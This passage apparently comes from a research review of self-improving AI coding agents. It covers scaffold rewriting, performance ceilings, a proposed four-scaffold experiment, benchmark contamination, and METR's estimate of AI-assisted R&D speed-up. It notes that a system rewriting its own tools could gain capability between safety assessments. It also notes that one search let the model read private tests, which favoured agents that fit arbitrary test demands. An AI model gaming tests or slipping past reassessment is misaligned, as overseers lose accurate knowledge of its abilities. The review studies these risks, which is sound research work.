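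Their argument begins with a quality score V that cannot exceed 1. If an agent starts at V₀ and gains ηₜ in round t, then

Σηₜ ≤ 1 − V₀.

With a maximum score of 1, an agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8 in total, so its gains per round must eventually shrink towards zero. This follows from the upper limit alone and would also be true of a human programmer.

While the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, the agent can approach the best result within that set but never pass it. A new tool may enlarge the set. For instance, an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation can check repairs that it previously could not. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set in this way, and that each model has a maximum quality that no scaffold can exceed. On these assumptions, gains may accelerate for a while. Gains of 2, 4,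 8, 16 and 32 points, for example, would take an agent from 20% to 82% before the ceiling forced them to shrink.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as the model. AI developers mostly reassess their models after events such as a new training run, so a system that rewrites its own tools between assessments could become more capable without triggering another one.

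Their own data don't settle the matter. They had an agent revise its work on 55 software repair tasks, and the average gain per round fell from 15.6 to 6.8 to 2.9 points with a Claude Sonnet model. But the program dropped each task once it passed, which left fewer and harder tasks for later rounds. In 401 programming sessions with AI help, developers changed less and less code from one saved version to the next. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may be how people edit with or without AI.

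They therefore propose an experiment, which they have not run. Researchers would give the same model four scaffolds:

- S0 has no tools.
- S1 can run tests.
- S2 can also search the code.
- S3 can also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would attempt the same tasks and run through every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. They would use coverage rather than first-attempt success as a proxy for the reachable set, because an agent may solve more tasks on its first attempt without being able to solve any new ones.

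If the argument is right, coverage should level off within S0, S1 and S2, at a higher level where the extra tools let the agent solve new tasks. Only S3 could show a plateau that rises during a run. If coverage were the same with all four scaffolds, the hypothesis would be false, at least for these tools. S3 is the most informative scaffold to test, because few people doubt that an agent that can run tests will solve more tasks than one without tools. The DGM's rising benchmark scores can't replace this experiment, since they mix tasks that the agent could already solve occasionally with tasks that it could not solve before.

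Some results suggest that strong models could still do much better on long or unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues' memory layer raised success in 35 of 37 pairings of a model and a benchmark, by as much as 32.2 points on the longest tasks. Both the model and the improver were fixed, so the gains show how much a better scaffold can still add, but not that recursion is needed to find one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could write tools and notes as it played. By contrast, the Self-Improving Coding Agent gained almost nothing on exam questions that its model could already answer.

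### Newer models in simple scaffolds

The strongest practical argument against relying on scaffold rewriting is that better models quickly overtook the evolved agents. The best agents from the two 2025 systems had solved about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they were tested on. By November 2025, newer models scored higher on the full benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line.

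*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from this scaffold and extends itself while it works. The agent can write its own tools as scripts, and after every step a short message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 points |
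| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 points |

Changing the model within the same simple scaffold changed the score by up to 14.4 points, while letting the model write tools added 3 to 5. Each of the four gains from writing tools is within the margin of error, although all are positive. Writing tools can also lower the scores of weak models. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it did not understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

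Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when it finishes a task and starts the next one with the original scaffold. Xia and colleagues leave saving useful tools to future work. The system therefore fails the condition of persistence across tasks. Its tools change the task agent for a single job, and it has no lasting improver that could get better.

One of the tools replaces, inserts or deletes text and warns if the old text is missing. The DGM had found a similar tool during a search that cost about $22,000. A newer model could write such a tool when needed, and with Claude 4.5 Sonnet the average cost per task rose only from $0.56 to $0.68. There is less reason to search for a tool in advance and store it if the model can recreate it cheaply.

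The effect of the model is even larger on DeepSWE. In its comparison of public scores, *TransHarness* lists 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 74% for GPT-6 Astra, both in the same lightweight scaffold. The paper's own method added 1.7 to 7.9 points. It raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 73.2% to 76.4%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's score in the lightweight scaffold. Rewriting a scaffold can therefore make up for only a small difference between models.

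Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also expect each model to have a ceiling. But the evidence above weakens the suggestion that long runs with a fixed model could become an important source of progress, at least in programming, where newer models need less help from their scaffolds.

### What the SWE-bench Verified scores still mean

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. Some of the benchmark's coding problems had appeared in the models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

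If a model has seen a problem in training, it may remember the fix instead of working it out. This affects comparisons between models most, because a newer model may have seen more of the problems or more discussion of them. Some of mini-SWE-agent's lead over the DGM could therefore come from memory. But the wide range of scores on DeepSWE makes it unlikely that memory explains all of the newer models' advantage.

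Comparisons within a single search are more reliable. The DGM's first and last agents and those in its fixed-improver control all used the same model, so they could all draw on any repairs it had memorized. The rise from 20% to 50% and the 11-point lead over the control are therefore still evidence that some scaffolds worked better than others on these tasks. But a better editing tool also helps a model reproduce a memorized repair, so part of the rise may not carry over to unfamiliar software.

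A test that rejects correct solutions lowers the score of every agent that submits them. It also makes the search more likely to select agents whose solutions meet the test's arbitrary demands. This risk was greater in the DGM, where o1 could read the private tests when it proposed changes. A score of 50% therefore does not show that an agent can fix half of all real software problems, and neither does the 53% that the Self-Improving Coding Agent reached on 50 tasks.

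### Loops that also train the model

A loop that includes training can change θ as well as Σ and so raise the ceiling, but this doesn't guarantee steady progress. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents collect training data for small language models over five rounds, reading the results before trying again. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, raised scores on unseen benchmarks by an average of 2.3 points. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, the round with the best feedback scores was not the last. The loop was only partly recursive, because the models it trained never took over choosing the data.

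At a large AI company, the improvement loop depends on researchers, who use current models to help develop the next ones. The new models then help with further research. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied this process with access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with the research.

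This is much closer to the acceleration Good had in mind than anything the five systems achieved, but it is less autonomous because people still direct the research. The evidence also differs in kind, because METR compared two periods and had no parallel version of Anthropic doing the same research without AI help. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.
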